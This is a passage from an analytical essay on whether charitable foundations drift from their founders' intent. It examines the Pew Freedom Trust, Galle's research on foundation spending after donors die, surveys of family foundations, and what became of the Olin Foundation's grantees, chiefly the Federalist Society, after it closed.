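Wooster conceded that family members sat on the board but said he understood that they did not speak publicly about Pew's work. He then relied on his general rule about conservative founders and liberal heirs. He saw no evidence that the Pews on the board shared the founders' commitment to liberty and traditional virtue, especially if they silently accepted a move to the left.

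Rimel won the argument about ties, because Wooster's factual claim was wrong. Wooster's answer offered no evidence about what these relatives believed, and their silence proves very little, since the founders had insisted on giving anonymously. But Rimel's letter did not address the other half of Wooster's charge, that Pew's leaders no longer shared the founders' values. Family ties don't settle that question, because a grandson may disagree with his grandfather about bureaucracy.

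Rimel (2012) made a fuller case, quoting a statement in which J. Howard Pew II said that the founders had deliberately made the institution flexible enough to take up new issues, and that most of the country's present problems "did not even exist 50 years ago". He thought a board on which the family held half the seats was in "an excellent position to ascertain donor intent". Rimel later quoted Joseph N. Pew III making a similar point. Wooster dismissed this as relying on "vague memories of long-dead grandparents", but Joseph III was a nephew of the founder J. Howard Pew and had joined the original board alongside him in 1948, so his opinion is probably the best evidence on Rimel's side.

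The argument from new problems works well for the Memorial Trust, which the siblings set up for broad purposes. It is much weaker for the Freedom Trust, because inflation, bureaucracy and government controls all persisted after J. Howard's death. Rimel said in 2000 that "we cannot divine" what he would have done in current circumstances. That may be true of climate change, but it's hard to believe he would have stopped funding every conservative organisation.

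### How far the charter reached

The charter bound only the Freedom Trust, one of the family's seven trusts. It held roughly a tenth of the family's charitable money in 1971 and supplies about a seventh of the trusts' payments today. The separation between the trusts was less clear in practice, because one committee chose the grants for all seven. SourceWatch's *Pew Charitable Trusts* quotes a passage from Pew's old website that describes the trusts as separate legal entities whose grantmaking followed "a single set of programmatic priorities".

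One possible defence of the trustees is that, because the trusts were managed together, they could have used the Freedom Trust's money for grants that suited its charter and let the other trusts pay for the rest. Religious grants were the obvious match. Around 2000, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pew Memorial Trust*, each of Pew's programme areas spent between $20 million and $50 million a year, about what the Freedom Trust would have supplied. But J. Howard had asked for work that connected Christianity with political freedom, which an ordinary religious grant doesn't necessarily do, and his first two aims concerned only government and markets. In 1993 the Freedom Trust's share of Pew's grants should have been around $20 million, and conservative groups received none of it.

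The Freedom Trust still exists, although InfluenceWatch maintains that the conversion to a public charity formally abolished it, along with all its restrictions. The trust files tax returns and had $823.5 million in assets in 2023, according to Lucido's *J Howard Pew Freedom Trust*. The mission on its return is now simply to support Pew. The conversion can't explain the change in grants, because most of that change had happened more than ten years earlier.

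Some of the restrictions seem to have survived too. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Consolidated Financial Statements and Independent Auditors’ Report* (2025) classes $59.4 million (17.68 percent) of the $336.3 million that Pew received from the seven trusts that year as donor-restricted, meaning Pew may use it only for certain purposes or at certain times. In the 2024 tax filings, the Freedom Trust and the Medical Trust together also supplied 17.68 percent of the seven trusts' payments, and no combination without the Freedom Trust comes within a percentage point of that. The previous year's accounts show the same match. Pew therefore probably still treats J. Howard's money as restricted. Since it spends nearly all its restricted income each year, it must also count some of its current work as meeting his terms.

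Few people are in a position to dispute that judgement. According to a tax return of the Memorial Trust, republished by the nonprofit data site Siviq, Pew can enforce the terms of the trusts when Glenmede presents its accounts to the Orphans' Court, the Pennsylvania court that supervises trusts. To enforce J. Howard's charter there, Pew would have to object to its own spending. The attorney general could also object, but the conversion went ahead with that office's knowledge.

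Written instructions may have slowed the change at Pew, but they did not prevent it. The Ford Foundation, whose founders left no political instructions, adopted an entirely new programme two years after Henry Ford's death. The Freedom Trust kept to its charter for about six years after J. Howard's death, and its conservative grants took another sixteen to disappear. The charter may not have caused the delay, since the men in charge for most of the 1970s had worked with J. Howard and might have continued his giving without it. Comparing the Freedom Trust with the six trusts that had no such instructions is a better test, and by 1993 none of the seven was funding conservative groups. The charter had no visible effect once the men who had worked with J. Howard were gone, although it still gives critics a much stronger case against Pew than against Ford.

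## How common drift is and what causes it

Critics singled out Ford and Pew because their politics had changed, so the two cases can't show how often foundations drift. The United States has more than 40,000 family foundations, and a few researchers have used tax returns, directories and surveys to study them in large numbers. In the most careful of these studies, Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown University, found that foundations behave differently after their donors die. But he measured how they spend and did not look at what they fund.

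### What changes when the last donor dies

Galle tested whether managers follow their donors' wishes or their own by comparing the same foundations before and after their last living donor died. Comparing old foundations with young ones wouldn't settle the question, because they may also differ in size, staffing and mission. The exact timing of a death is largely chance, and a foundation's size or mission is unlikely to change abruptly at the same moment. If its spending changes abruptly then, the donor's absence is probably the cause.

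Public tax returns don't show donors' names, so Galle used the Foundation Directory, a reference work that has appeared about every three years since the early 1960s and lists the larger foundations' donors and whether each donor is alive. The economist Ben Marx had made a database from the volumes up to 1992, and he, Galle and a colleague later added the 1998 edition. After leaving out corporate and community foundations, Galle had about 29,000 yearly records from some 6,200 foundations.

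After the last donor's death, overhead rose by about 12 percent and the payout rate fell by about 7 percent. Galle's summary defines overhead as administrative costs relative to grants, but he calculates it as a share of all spending. Both figures are relative changes. Overhead averaged 16.5 percent of spending, so it rose by about 2 percentage points. Payout averaged 9.1 percent of assets, so it fell by about 0.6 points. A foundation with $100 million would give away roughly $8.5 million a year instead of $9.1 million. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 4 to 21 percent for overhead and 2 to 12 percent for payout.

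Galle found that going from two living donors to one had no measurable effect, which suggests that what matters is whether any donor is alive to monitor the foundation, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Administrative costs themselves were about 14 percent lower while a donor was alive, so a fall in grants alone doesn't explain why overhead rose as a share of spending. Overhead also rose at foundations that paid their officers, so the cost of replacing a donor who had worked unpaid probably doesn't explain the increase either. Galle could not rule out that some donors wanted their heirs to draw salaries from the foundation.

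The payout result is less certain. When Galle added tax data to allow for investment returns, the overhead effect nearly doubled, to 23 percent, but the payout effect was no longer statistically significant. A bequest could also cause a fall in payout, because many donors leave their foundation a large sum, which raises its assets at once, while its grants may take years to catch up. Olin's foundation was still giving slowly three years after his death, under trustees he had picked. Galle did not adjust the payout estimate for the size of the endowment, because he had used the endowment to calculate payout. Payout was also highest in the last few years before the donor's death, so part of the later fall may just be the end of hurried giving by dying donors.

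None of this shows which causes received the money. Galle suspects that overhead and payout are "only the tip of the agency iceberg". He reasons that if managers depart from donors' wishes on matters anyone can work out from a tax return, they probably depart further on choices that are harder to observe, such as the foundation's mission. Capital Research Center's *Cats and Mice, Donors and Their Foundations* welcomed his findings as support for donors who want to guard their intent, ideally by spending everything during their lifetimes.

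That claim goes beyond the evidence. Galle describes managers who want safe, comfortable jobs, and the safest course for them is often to renew the founder's old grants. How carefully a foundation spends its money doesn't determine whether it stays loyal to its founder's politics.

### What older foundations fund

*Family foundations change their priorities over time*, published in The Conversation, describes a study of 424 family foundations that had each lasted at least ten years, using records from as far back as 1955. Their assets averaged just over $6 million. The longer a foundation existed, the more its priorities changed. Support for religious causes declined, especially Christian ones. Foundations that had favoured local hospitals, literacy and care for older people in the 1950s moved towards conservation, civil rights and women's rights, and more recently towards racial inequality,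 mental health and climate change. Their geographic focus changed more slowly, and twenty-five years after the first record, 65 percent still supported organisations near where the founder had lived.

Changing priorities are therefore normal, but it's unclear how much of the change was drift. The researchers compared later grants with earlier ones, but early grants are only a rough guide to what a founder would want decades later. A donor who paid for a polio ward in 1955 would hardly want her trustees to keep it open today. Americans also became less religious over the period, so some founders might have made the same changes had they lived.

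*Trends 2020* (Born, 2019) reports a survey that asked trustees of more than 500 family foundations about their loyalty to the founder's intent. Of the foundations with an active founder, 76 percent said they followed that intent closely, compared with 51 percent of those without one (*Good Governance—and Other Not-so Secret Recipes for Making Family Foundations Work*, 2019). The other 49 percent had not necessarily drifted, since some followed the intent "somewhat closely" and some founders had expressed no specific intent. But boards that have drifted may sincerely believe they are loyal, as Pew's leaders seem to have done.

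The National Center for Family Philanthropy has also asked what influences foundations' giving "a lot", and founders matter less than they did.

| | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding donors' wishes influence giving a lot | 76% | 67% | 58% |
| Mission and programme areas influence giving a lot | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Needs of grantseekers influence giving a lot | 23% | 26% | 43% |
| Founders or their generation sit on the board | 73% | 61% | 50% |

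This may look like drift in progress only because the later surveys reached more foundations whose founders had died or retired. In the last row, the share of boards with a founder or another member of the founding generation fell by 23 points, more than the 18-point fall in the founders' influence. The sampling method also changed in 2024, which makes this explanation more likely.

### Five possible causes

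Galle's own explanation is that managers control money nobody can withhold. A living donor can give in instalments and stop if she dislikes the results, but once she is dead the managers have the whole endowment whatever they do. Their behaviour should then change fairly suddenly at her death, and change less where somebody else can hold them to account. *Valuing the Right to Sue* (Galle 2017) reports some support for the second prediction. When states gave donors the right to sue, foundations' overhead and executive pay fell by 5 to 10 percent on average, although the same laws usually changed other rules too. The theory explains high costs and slow spending, but not why grants would move towards any particular politics.

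Boards that choose their own successors should change more slowly, as one generation of trustees replaces another. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Generations of Giving* (2004) follows a family foundation through its first fifty years. The family scattered and began to disagree about what to fund. The board added spouses, siblings and eventually people from outside the family, while hired staff took over more of the work. Kellogg Insight's *All in the Family* describes research by Ward and Lungeanu on the 200 largest independent foundations. They found that a family foundation's grants typically spread over more fields once younger relatives dominated the board or the family's share of the seats fell.

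Trustees with different interests might settle their disagreements by funding a bit of everything, which dilutes the founder's purpose without reversing it. A foundation's work can also change even when the founder's relatives stay in charge. In a letter published by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (2017), the Surdna Foundation called itself "a force for social justice" and said that descendants of its founder still largely governed it after 100 years. Pew is a clearer case because the founder's views are on record and his relatives held half the board seats.

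Conservatives mostly blame hired staff, who come from a profession whose members tend to share the same politics. If they are right, foundations should drift towards that profession's opinions, and those with the most staff should drift furthest. The data on staff opinions are lopsided. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Politics of Giving* (2008) reports that Democrats received 98 percent of the money that employees of the 25 wealthiest foundations gave to federal candidates and parties in 2007 and 2008. Capital Research Center's *97% of Political Contributions by Employees of Top Foundations Went to Democrats* (2022) gives almost the same figure for 15 top foundations in 2019 and 2020.

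These figures cover only people who made reportable contributions, generally of $200 or more. About a third of the 2008 money came from Eli and Edythe Broad, the living founders of their foundations. Even so, such a wide gap is unlikely to be an accident of who chose to donate. It is harder to tell whether staff opinions change the grants. The 424 family foundations in the long-run study moved in the direction the staff theory predicts, but changing times could have moved them the same way.

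If changing times cause drift, foundations should move together, whoever runs them, and move back when the political climate turns. The recent history of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) fits this well. Large foundations widely adopted the language of DEI after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. *The Retreat from DEI* tracks 67 DEI terms on 3,612 archived web pages from 13 large foundations. Among the nine with data for both years, median use fell by about 40 percent between 2023 and 2025, after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and the Trump administration attacked DEI programmes. With only nine foundations, the fall is of borderline statistical significance.

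ProPublica found that many nonprofits added DEI terms to the mission statements in their tax filings after 2020 and later removed them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), from the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, compared the websites of 773 foundations in March 2025 with copies archived before the 2024 election. Nearly 10 percent had deleted or toned down references to race or gender, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Few boards could have replaced most of their members in those months, so outside pressure is a likelier cause than board turnover.

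Foundations may have changed their language more than their grantmaking. Mika (2025) reports in *One in five foundations expect changes in grantmaking focus following 2024 election* that 21 percent of 520 foundations expected the election to change their focus. About two-thirds of those that explained a planned change wanted to replace lost federal money or support causes they considered under threat, such as civil rights and immigration. In a similar survey in 2019, 12 percent had changed their grantmaking because of the 2016 election.

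Living founders respond to the times too. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of family foundations focusing on the environment rose from 18 to 30 percent, and the share focusing on human and civil rights rose from 10 to 24 percent. The share focusing on poverty, hunger and homelessness fell from 27 to 14 percent. Founders were still active in 56 percent of the foundations in both surveys, so they probably made or approved many of these changes, and a change the founder makes isn't drift. Some families may also have kept supporting a cause outside the foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Family Foundations Are Bigger and Some Are Giving More* notes that many also give through donor-advised funds or political groups.

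Vague instructions affect how far a foundation can drift, while the other causes push it in a particular direction. If vagueness matters, foundations with precise terms should drift less. One of Mika's respondents said it would not refocus for political reasons because its areas were "determined by our Indenture" (its founding document). But J. Howard Pew's charter was precise about politics and still failed to prevent drift once the men who had known him were gone. Precise wording probably works best when it names a place or a type of recipient, which outsiders can check more easily than loyalty to free markets.

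### Whether drift always runs to the left

The best-known claim about the direction of drift comes from a magazine column, *O'Sullivan's First Law* (O'Sullivan, 1989), which proposed that "all organizations that are not actually right-wing will over time become left-wing". O'Sullivan was complaining about an Amnesty International advertisement against the death penalty, and he gave the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and the Episcopal Church as examples. He thought that people who work for such bodies tend to dislike business and profit. He also borrowed Robert Michels's argument that permanent officials gradually bend any organisation to their own interests.

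The exception for organisations that are "actually right-wing" makes the law difficult to test, because its defenders can say that any foundation that moved left was never really right-wing. The Bradley Foundation, which has stayed conservative, fits the exception. But J. Howard Pew's trust was right-wing by any ordinary definition, and it still stopped funding conservative groups. Conservative donors can therefore rely on the exception less than it might seem.

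The study of 424 family foundations is better evidence for a leftward trend than O'Sullivan's three examples, because it found no sign of foundations shifting to conservative priorities as they aged. But some of the trend reflects a change in the whole country. Civil rights grants that were controversial in 1955 would seem fairly ordinary now, so a foundation could move a long way from its early grants and still be no further left than its neighbours.

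A leftward trend could also arise if foundations simply drift towards whatever most trustees and staff believe. If 80 of 100 founders are to the right of the typical trustee and 20 are to the left, and half of each group's foundations drift towards the typical trustee's views, 40 foundations will move left and 10 will move right, even though both groups were equally likely to drift. The numbers are invented, but Wooster himself holds that people who make great fortunes tend to be conservative. A conservative founder faces the same risk under either theory, but a founder well to the left of the typical trustee is safe if O'Sullivan is right and in danger if foundations drift towards the typical trustee's views.

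Some foundations move to the right. The Bradley Foundation's grants shifted sharply towards conservative policy groups after 1985, though this probably brought them closer to Harry Bradley's own views. The retreat from DEI language was also a move away from the left, at least in public statements.

Many funders hardly change what they support. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) draws on 3.6 million tax forms from 2010 to 2019 and covers 926,124 grants among nonprofits that fund or carry out research. Donors' ties to the organisations they supported became more entrenched over time, and donors strongly preferred local recipients. This suggests that habit strongly influences grantmaking, and habit can preserve a founder's choices even when nobody is trying to. The finding may not apply to ideological foundations, because science is less politically contested than economic policy.

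### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* argues for O'Sullivan's law from three cases: the Ford Foundation, the University of Buckingham and Britain's Esmée Fairbairn Foundation. Ian Fairbairn, a financier who championed unit trusts (pooled investment funds), created the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation in 1961. It supported economic research in its early years and now gives priority to the natural world, climate action, and racial and migrant justice. The change is large, but the article infers Fairbairn's "likely" emphasis on free markets from his career, much as critics of the Ford Foundation do with Henry Ford.

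Even if all three had clearly drifted, they would not show how common drift is, because the writer chose them for having changed. Ten proven cases would mean a rate of 50 percent if there were 20 comparable foundations, and 2 percent if there were 500. Fleishman's list has the same fault, because he chose foundations that had stayed loyal. Publicity skews the lists further, because conservative groups look for foundations that have turned against free enterprise, but hardly anybody campaigns against one that has drifted from funding opera to funding hospitals.

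A study that could measure the rate of drift would start with every foundation above a certain size in an old directory, including those that later closed. One group would use the charters, letters and early grants to record what each founder wanted, without knowing what happened later. Another group would classify each foundation's grants at five-year intervals, without knowing which foundation made them. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how large and lasting a change must be to count as drift.

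They would then need a comparison group to separate drift from changing times. Suppose they score grants from 0 (furthest left) to 100 (furthest right). Foundations whose founders have died move from 70 to 45 over thirty years, while similar foundations with living founders move from 70 to 60. The first group moved 25 points left and the second 10, so about 15 points would be due to the founders' absence. As in Galle's study, they could use the dates of founders' deaths to help test whether losing the founder caused the change.

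Much of the technology already exists. *Political ideology of nonprofit organizations* places more than 150,000 American nonprofits on a political scale by matching their mission statements to speeches in Congress. Scoring each grantee similarly would give a rough idea of a foundation's politics. *The Battle of Ideas* (Escobar Salce, 2021) uses ideological distance to study why donors fund particular universities. *Climate Philanthropy Under Pressure* (Evard, 2025), a master's thesis, codes 73,708 grants from five large foundations by whether they concerned the climate.

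The largest new resource is a database from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. *Introducing SOURCE* (Tan, 2026) describes how a language model sorted nearly 1.1 million foundation grants to colleges and universities by topic. They date from 2008 to 2025 and total more than $90 billion. But the data are robust only from 2020, when electronic tax filing became compulsory, and about 40 percent of the money went to grants with no specific stated purpose. The Charles Koch Foundation, which supports classical liberal ideas, describes nearly all its grants as "educational programs" or "general operating support". Researchers would often have to judge such grants by who received them. They would also have to collect many of the grants from paper records for the decades in which most twentieth-century founders died.

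## What became of Olin's causes after it closed

John M. Olin's trustees spent his fortune as he had asked, so no later board could use it to fund people he disagreed with. But he had also wanted to change how Americans thought about business and government. After the foundation closed in 2005, that work depended on its former grantees, who had to raise money elsewhere and could change direction without consulting anyone who had known him. One of them, the Federalist Society, became far more powerful with other donors' money than it had been while the foundation was open.

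### What the foundation paid for

Powerbase's *John M Olin Foundation* lists Harvard as the largest grantee from 1985 to 2005, with $26 million, followed by Chicago, Washington University and Yale. Seven of the ten largest grantees were universities, which received about $111 million in total. The other three were think tanks, the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Manhattan Institute, which received about $22 million in total. Powerbase also lists donations by Olin in 2013, eight years after it closed, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

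Olin's largest project was law and economics, which uses economic methods to study how legal rules affect people's behaviour. A scholar in this field might ask whether making manufacturers pay for every accident prevents enough injuries to justify the higher prices. Olin began in 1974 with $100,000 for a centre at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. By 2002 it had spent more than $68 million on the subject, about a fifth of the $343 million in total contributions listed in Militarist Monitor's *John M. Olin Foundation*. James Piereson, who ran the foundation, told the New York Times in 2005 that he saw the field as "a way into the law schools" because he thought economic analysis made people more conservative. The article is excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Right-Wing Olin Foundation, Major Benefactor of Law & Economics, is Closing Up*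 (2005).

The same article shows how little some of the best-known grants cost, and that some expensive ones failed.

| Grant | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A law students' conference, 1982 | $20,000 | The students founded the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers |
| Charles Murray, social scientist | $25,000 | *Losing Ground* (1984), an influential attack on welfare programmes |
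| David Brock, journalist | $5,000 | *The Real Anita Hill* (1993), for which Brock later apologised |
| Law and economics at Duke and the University of Pennsylvania | More than $500,000 each | Olin ended both programmes because they had too little impact |

Piereson told Givers, Doers, & Thinkers that the foundation couldn't plan such books and only helped to pay for the "platforms" that made them possible, such as magazines, fellowships and university centres. John Miller, the foundation's historian, also plays down its role in elections. In an interview with Hartmann and Schmidt (2021), he described its legacy as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative student newspapers, and the secure place of law and economics in law schools.

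### Steven Teles on why it worked

Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who is not a conservative, gives the most detailed explanation in his 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. He credits the funders with three habits.

Olin made small grants to many people, expecting most to fail, an approach Teles calls "spread betting". Fifty grants the size of the one for the 1982 conference would have cost $1 million, so Olin could absorb the loss if forty-nine of them failed. Piereson remembers being puzzled when the students came back wanting a national office, but the foundation paid for someone to run one and gave more as the group grew.

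The funders also learned from failure. In the 1970s conservatives set up regional law firms to oppose liberal public-interest lawyers. According to the Claremont Review of Books's summary of Teles's account, these firms mostly filed supporting briefs in cases that mattered to their business patrons. Michael Horowitz, a lawyer who later worked in the Reagan administration, wrote a scathing memo that circulated widely among conservative foundations. He argued that the firms looked like mouthpieces for business, and that conservatives should instead represent underdogs whom large institutions had treated unfairly. In 1991 two disillusioned veterans of the older firms put this into practice by founding the Institute for Justice, which defended hairdressers and taxi drivers against licensing rules.

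Finally, the foundations had stable leadership. Teles names Richard Larry at the Sarah Scaife Foundation, Michael Joyce at Bradley and Piereson at Olin, and Philanthropy Daily's review of the book notes that all three held their posts for a very long time. They could keep backing a group for years before it had much to show. Piereson estimates that the Federalist Society took about 20 years to reach full strength.

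This last habit is a reason to keep the same leader for a long time, which a foundation can do with or without a closing date. Olin's limited term made this easier, because Piereson could stay from 1985 until the foundation closed, but Scaife and Bradley also kept leaders for a long time and are still open. A permanent foundation must eventually replace a long-serving leader, and may choose a poor successor.

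Teles also told Hartmann that philanthropy often matters most when an organisation is starting and less once it has grown. If so, Olin's closure harmed its established grantees less than it would have in the 1980s, although new groups lost a possible early backer.

### The university centres

Several of the law and economics centres still carry Olin's name. Stanford's has run since 1987, according to Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics*, and Nonprofit Quarterly lists others at Virginia, Harvard and Yale. Olin's last grants helped sustain the centres. Stanford received a final $3 million, and in 2003 Harvard Law School received $10 million, the largest foundation grant in its history. Steven Shavell, who directed the Harvard centre, hoped to make the money last "a good many years", Blenkinsopp reported in *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift*.

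If the $10 million earned 5 percent a year above inflation, a careful university could spend about $800,000 a year for twenty years, or $500,000 a year forever. Olin's policy was not to fund endowments, but a university that spends a large gift slowly gets much the same result, and the foundation has no say in the spending after it closes.

New donors also arrived. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) describes another foundation's plan to put an initial $10 million into research on law and economic growth, including $2.8 million for researchers at eight law schools, among them Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Columbia. Olin's money had made the subject respectable enough for a later funder to find good researchers at the best-known schools.

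The surviving centres probably make Olin's record look better than it was, because a centre that closed in, say, 2010 is easier to overlook than one that still has a website with Olin's name on it. The failures at Duke and Pennsylvania are known only because Olin itself ended those programmes and said so.

It is also unclear how much the centres did for conservatism. *Claremont Review of Books* points out that law and economics was the most successful part of the conservative legal movement and the least reliably conservative. Plenty of its scholars are liberals, and some conservatives dislike its individualism. Brian Leiter, the philosopher and law professor who runs Leiter Reports, was a critic of the foundation. He thought its one redeeming quality was that it gave law schools money without interfering. He also maintained that, outside the universities, law and economics had changed only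 antitrust law.

Piereson is gloomier about campuses in general. The foundation tried to resist what he calls the race and gender movement in universities, but he says it "couldn't stop it". He doubts that anyone could now start a centre like the one Olin funded for Allan Bloom, the Chicago professor who wrote *The Closing of the American Mind*, partly because the scholars to staff it may no longer be there. This was a serious failure, since Olin set out to change what students at places like Cornell thought of business. The failure was already clear while the foundation was still spending heavily, so its closure can't be the main reason.

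### The Federalist Society's growth

Around 2004 the Federalist Society had more than 25,000 members and a budget of just over $4 million, according to Scripps College's *Eugene B. Meyer*, a profile of its director. The society now counts 90,000 people in its network and has lawyers' chapters in 220 cities. The later figures below come from the tax returns in ProPublica's *Federalist Society For Law & Public Policy Studies*.

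| Financial year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $9.6 million | $11.4 million |
| 2016 | $26.6 million | $15.9 million |
| 2019 | $23.3 million | $23.2 million |
| 2022 | $33.9 million | $24.5 million |
| 2024 | $22.5 million | $27.7 million |

Adjusted for inflation, spending in 2024 was about four times the 2004 budget. The society ran deficits of roughly $5 million in both 2023 and 2024 but still had $34 million in net assets.

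The Federalist Society's influence grew even faster than its budget. Leonard Leo, then one of its executives, compiled the list from which Donald Trump chose three Supreme Court justices in his first term, giving the court a 6-3 conservative majority. This happened more than a decade after Olin closed, and Piereson says nobody at the foundation foresaw it. In 1982 they knew only that conservatives had almost no presence in the law and had to start somewhere.

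Other donors paid for the growth. Impala's *The Federalist Society for Law and Public Policy Studies* lists DonorsTrust, The 85 Fund and the Sarah Scaife Foundation among the major funders. Cause IQ records a $5.2 million grant from DonorsTrust, a donor-advised fund popular with conservatives. That is more than a fifth of the society's 2024 revenue. Eugene Meyer, whom the students had hired with Olin's help, ran the society for over 40 years. He gave it the steady leadership that Teles admired in the foundations, and did so for about twenty years longer than Olin could.

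### When a funder leaves

The Federalist Society was so successful that its experience may reveal little about ordinary grantees. Behrens and Gordillo (2019), in *Foundation Exits*, surveyed foundations and nonprofits for the Johnson Center for Philanthropy at Grand Valley State University. Of the 18 nonprofits that had lost a funder, nearly 80 percent said the loss had hurt their work, and over 60 percent had cut or ended programmes. One nonprofit that had received steady grants for eight or nine years got less than three months' notice. Someone there said the fallout "probably actually cost us more than we actually received."

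The foundations and nonprofits remembered these departures differently. Sixty-four percent of the foundations said they had helped grantees build their capacity before leaving, but only 6 percent of the nonprofits recalled such help. The foundations usually reported giving two or three years' notice, while the nonprofits more often reported a year or less.

Nearly 70 percent of the nonprofits said they had not depended on the funder, but most of them had to change their programmes or organisation. That casts some doubt on Piereson's rule of thumb that a group getting less than 5 percent of its budget from Olin could do without the money. Such a group would probably survive, but it might have to drop the work Olin cared about.

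The survey is far too small to settle much. Only 43 of the 407 organisations contacted finished it, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the foundations were permanent ones that had left a field but still made grants elsewhere. Just three nonprofits had lost a funder that was closing. They rated its fairness at 6.67 out of 7, against 4.43 among nonprofits whose funder had changed strategy. Three answers are too few to prove anything, but it makes sense that people would resent a closure less than being dropped for somebody else. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2017), an article in the Foundation Review, concluded that too little was known about what happens after funders leave, and Behrens and Gordillo found that few foundations go back to check.

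The Searle Freedom Trust may soon provide better evidence. Tolan (2024), who examined its grants for CNN, reported that it had given more than $200 million over a decade. Only the Sarah Scaife Foundation had reported giving more to a selection of prominent conservative nonprofits between 2020 and 2022. The trust had to close by the end of 2025. In 2024 it made 80 grants totaling $18.9 million, according to Grantable's *The Searle Freedom Trust*. It made about a fifth fewer grants than in 2023, but the average grant was a fifth larger. Olin had similarly planned to end with bigger gifts to fewer groups. The trust had $22.4 million left at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Searle Freedom Trust*.

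It is too early to tell how Searle's grantees are coping. Their tax returns for 2026, the first full year without Searle, will not be available until 2027 at the earliest, and grants Searle made just before closing may hide the loss for a few years after that.

### When grantees change their minds

A closed foundation has no future grants to withhold from a grantee that abandons the foundation's cause. Olin's trustees could stop funding Duke when it disappointed them, but they can no longer do that to Heritage or the Federalist Society, which Olin money helped to build. If such groups drift from Olin's aims, closing may only have moved the problem from the foundation to its grantees.

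In its statement of purpose, quoted in SourceWatch's *John M. Olin Foundation*, Olin promised to support institutions on which "constitutional government and private enterprise" rest. That promise is a standard for judging what became of its causes, but since 2016 conservatives have disagreed sharply about what those words require, above all over tariffs and presidential power.

In May 2025 the US Court of International Trade ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority by imposing tariffs on nearly every country. A higher court soon put the ruling on hold. Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025) reported that Trump blamed the Federalist Society for "bad advice" about judges and called Leo a "sleazebag". The accusation was odd, because the one Trump appointee on the panel was a Democrat. Congress requires a partisan balance on that court, and The New York Times' *Trump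 Bashing the Federalist Society Asserts Autonomy on Judge Picks* (2025) describes him as far from a typical Federalist Society choice. But Trump and Leo's allies did disagree about trade. According to ABA Journal, a group with ties to Leo had sued the administration over tariffs.

On trade, Leo's circle stayed close to Olin's belief in private enterprise and suffered politically for it. Heritage's position is less clear than a free-market think tank's would probably have been in the 1980s. John Malcolm, who directed Heritage's legal centre, told Bloomberg Tax that Trump risked "needlessly offending an ally". Yet *Mandate for Leadership*, the think tank's 2023 policy book for the next conservative president, included one essay for tariffs and another for free trade.

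The argument over presidential power is less clear-cut. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court* reports a series of decisions that year that significantly expanded the president's authority. A supporter can say that this restores constitutional government, since regulators now answer to an elected president. A critic can say that it is bad for private enterprise, since a president who controls every regulator can punish any company he dislikes. Readers can't tell from Olin's statement which of them is right.

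The day after *Slaughter*, the court ruled against Trump, holding that nearly all children born on American soil are citizens, a rule he had tried to change. The Federalist Society's *The Future of Birthright Citizenship* (2026) announced a discussion of what might come next. That is typical of the society, which endorses neither policies nor judicial candidates. Its founders remembered how a conservative youth group had split in 1969 and wanted to avoid a similar split. An organisation without official positions can't easily abandon them, although its members' views may shift.

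So far the society looks fairly steady. Sheldon Gilbert, its president since January 2025, has worked for the US Chamber of Commerce and the Institute for Justice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sheldon Gilbert* (2024) describes him as a "fusionist", meaning that he combines free-market and traditional conservatism, and Olin would probably have approved of him. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025) found that the first five judicial nominees of Trump's second term were all members. But Trump also nominated his own former defence lawyer, Emil Bove, to an appeals court. Membership still helps a candidate, though the society's allies may have less influence over who is chosen.

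### Could a living foundation have done better?

A surviving Olin foundation could at least have stopped funding groups that disappointed it. The effect would have depended on how badly those groups needed the money. Olin gave Heritage about $410,000 a year on average between 1985 and 2005, too little to change the direction of such a large organisation.

The trustees would also have had to agree on who had drifted, and they might have drifted with everyone else. In his 2025 interview, Piereson complained that earlier governments had used federal money to build up diversity programmes in universities. He then evidently approved of Trump's threat to withdraw federal money from universities that kept them. A strict believer in limited government might object to both policies. Few people knew Olin's wishes better than Piereson, so finding loyal trustees would not have settled who had drifted.

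Searle's trustees faced the same difficulty while their foundation was still open. They had a six-page statement from the founder, but Kimberly Dennis, who ran the trust, said its board meetings were "more like séances" because the trustees kept asking what he would have done. They gave large sums to the America First Policy Institute, staffed by former Trump officials, and $100,000 to a group associated with Mike Pence, the former vice president and a more traditional conservative. Either they thought both groups served Searle's aims or they were hedging.

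A grantee can also change for the better. Teles counted the Pacific Legal Foundation among the regional law firms that had failed. Decker recounts in *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* that lawyers from Ronald Reagan's administration in California created it in 1973 to defend the state government against liberal lawsuits. Within a year the firm had begun suing government agencies on behalf of property owners, and in 1987 it won an important Supreme Court case. It has since won others, against wetlands protections and a California law that helped farm unions. A donor who had held the firm to its original purpose would have prevented its best work. Teles's verdict also looks premature now, which is a reason not to judge Olin's grantees too early.

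### How much of this closing achieved

William Schambra, a conservative who has worked in philanthropy, doubts that the foundations were decisive. In his 2006 lecture *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?*, he argued that American liberalism was in serious trouble by the late 1960s, before most conservative think tanks and foundations were active. The government, he said, had rushed untested social theories into the War on Poverty, and the New Left attacked distant experts as fiercely as any conservative did. On this view, Olin and its allies copied a network that liberals had built decades earlier, when liberal ideas were already failing.

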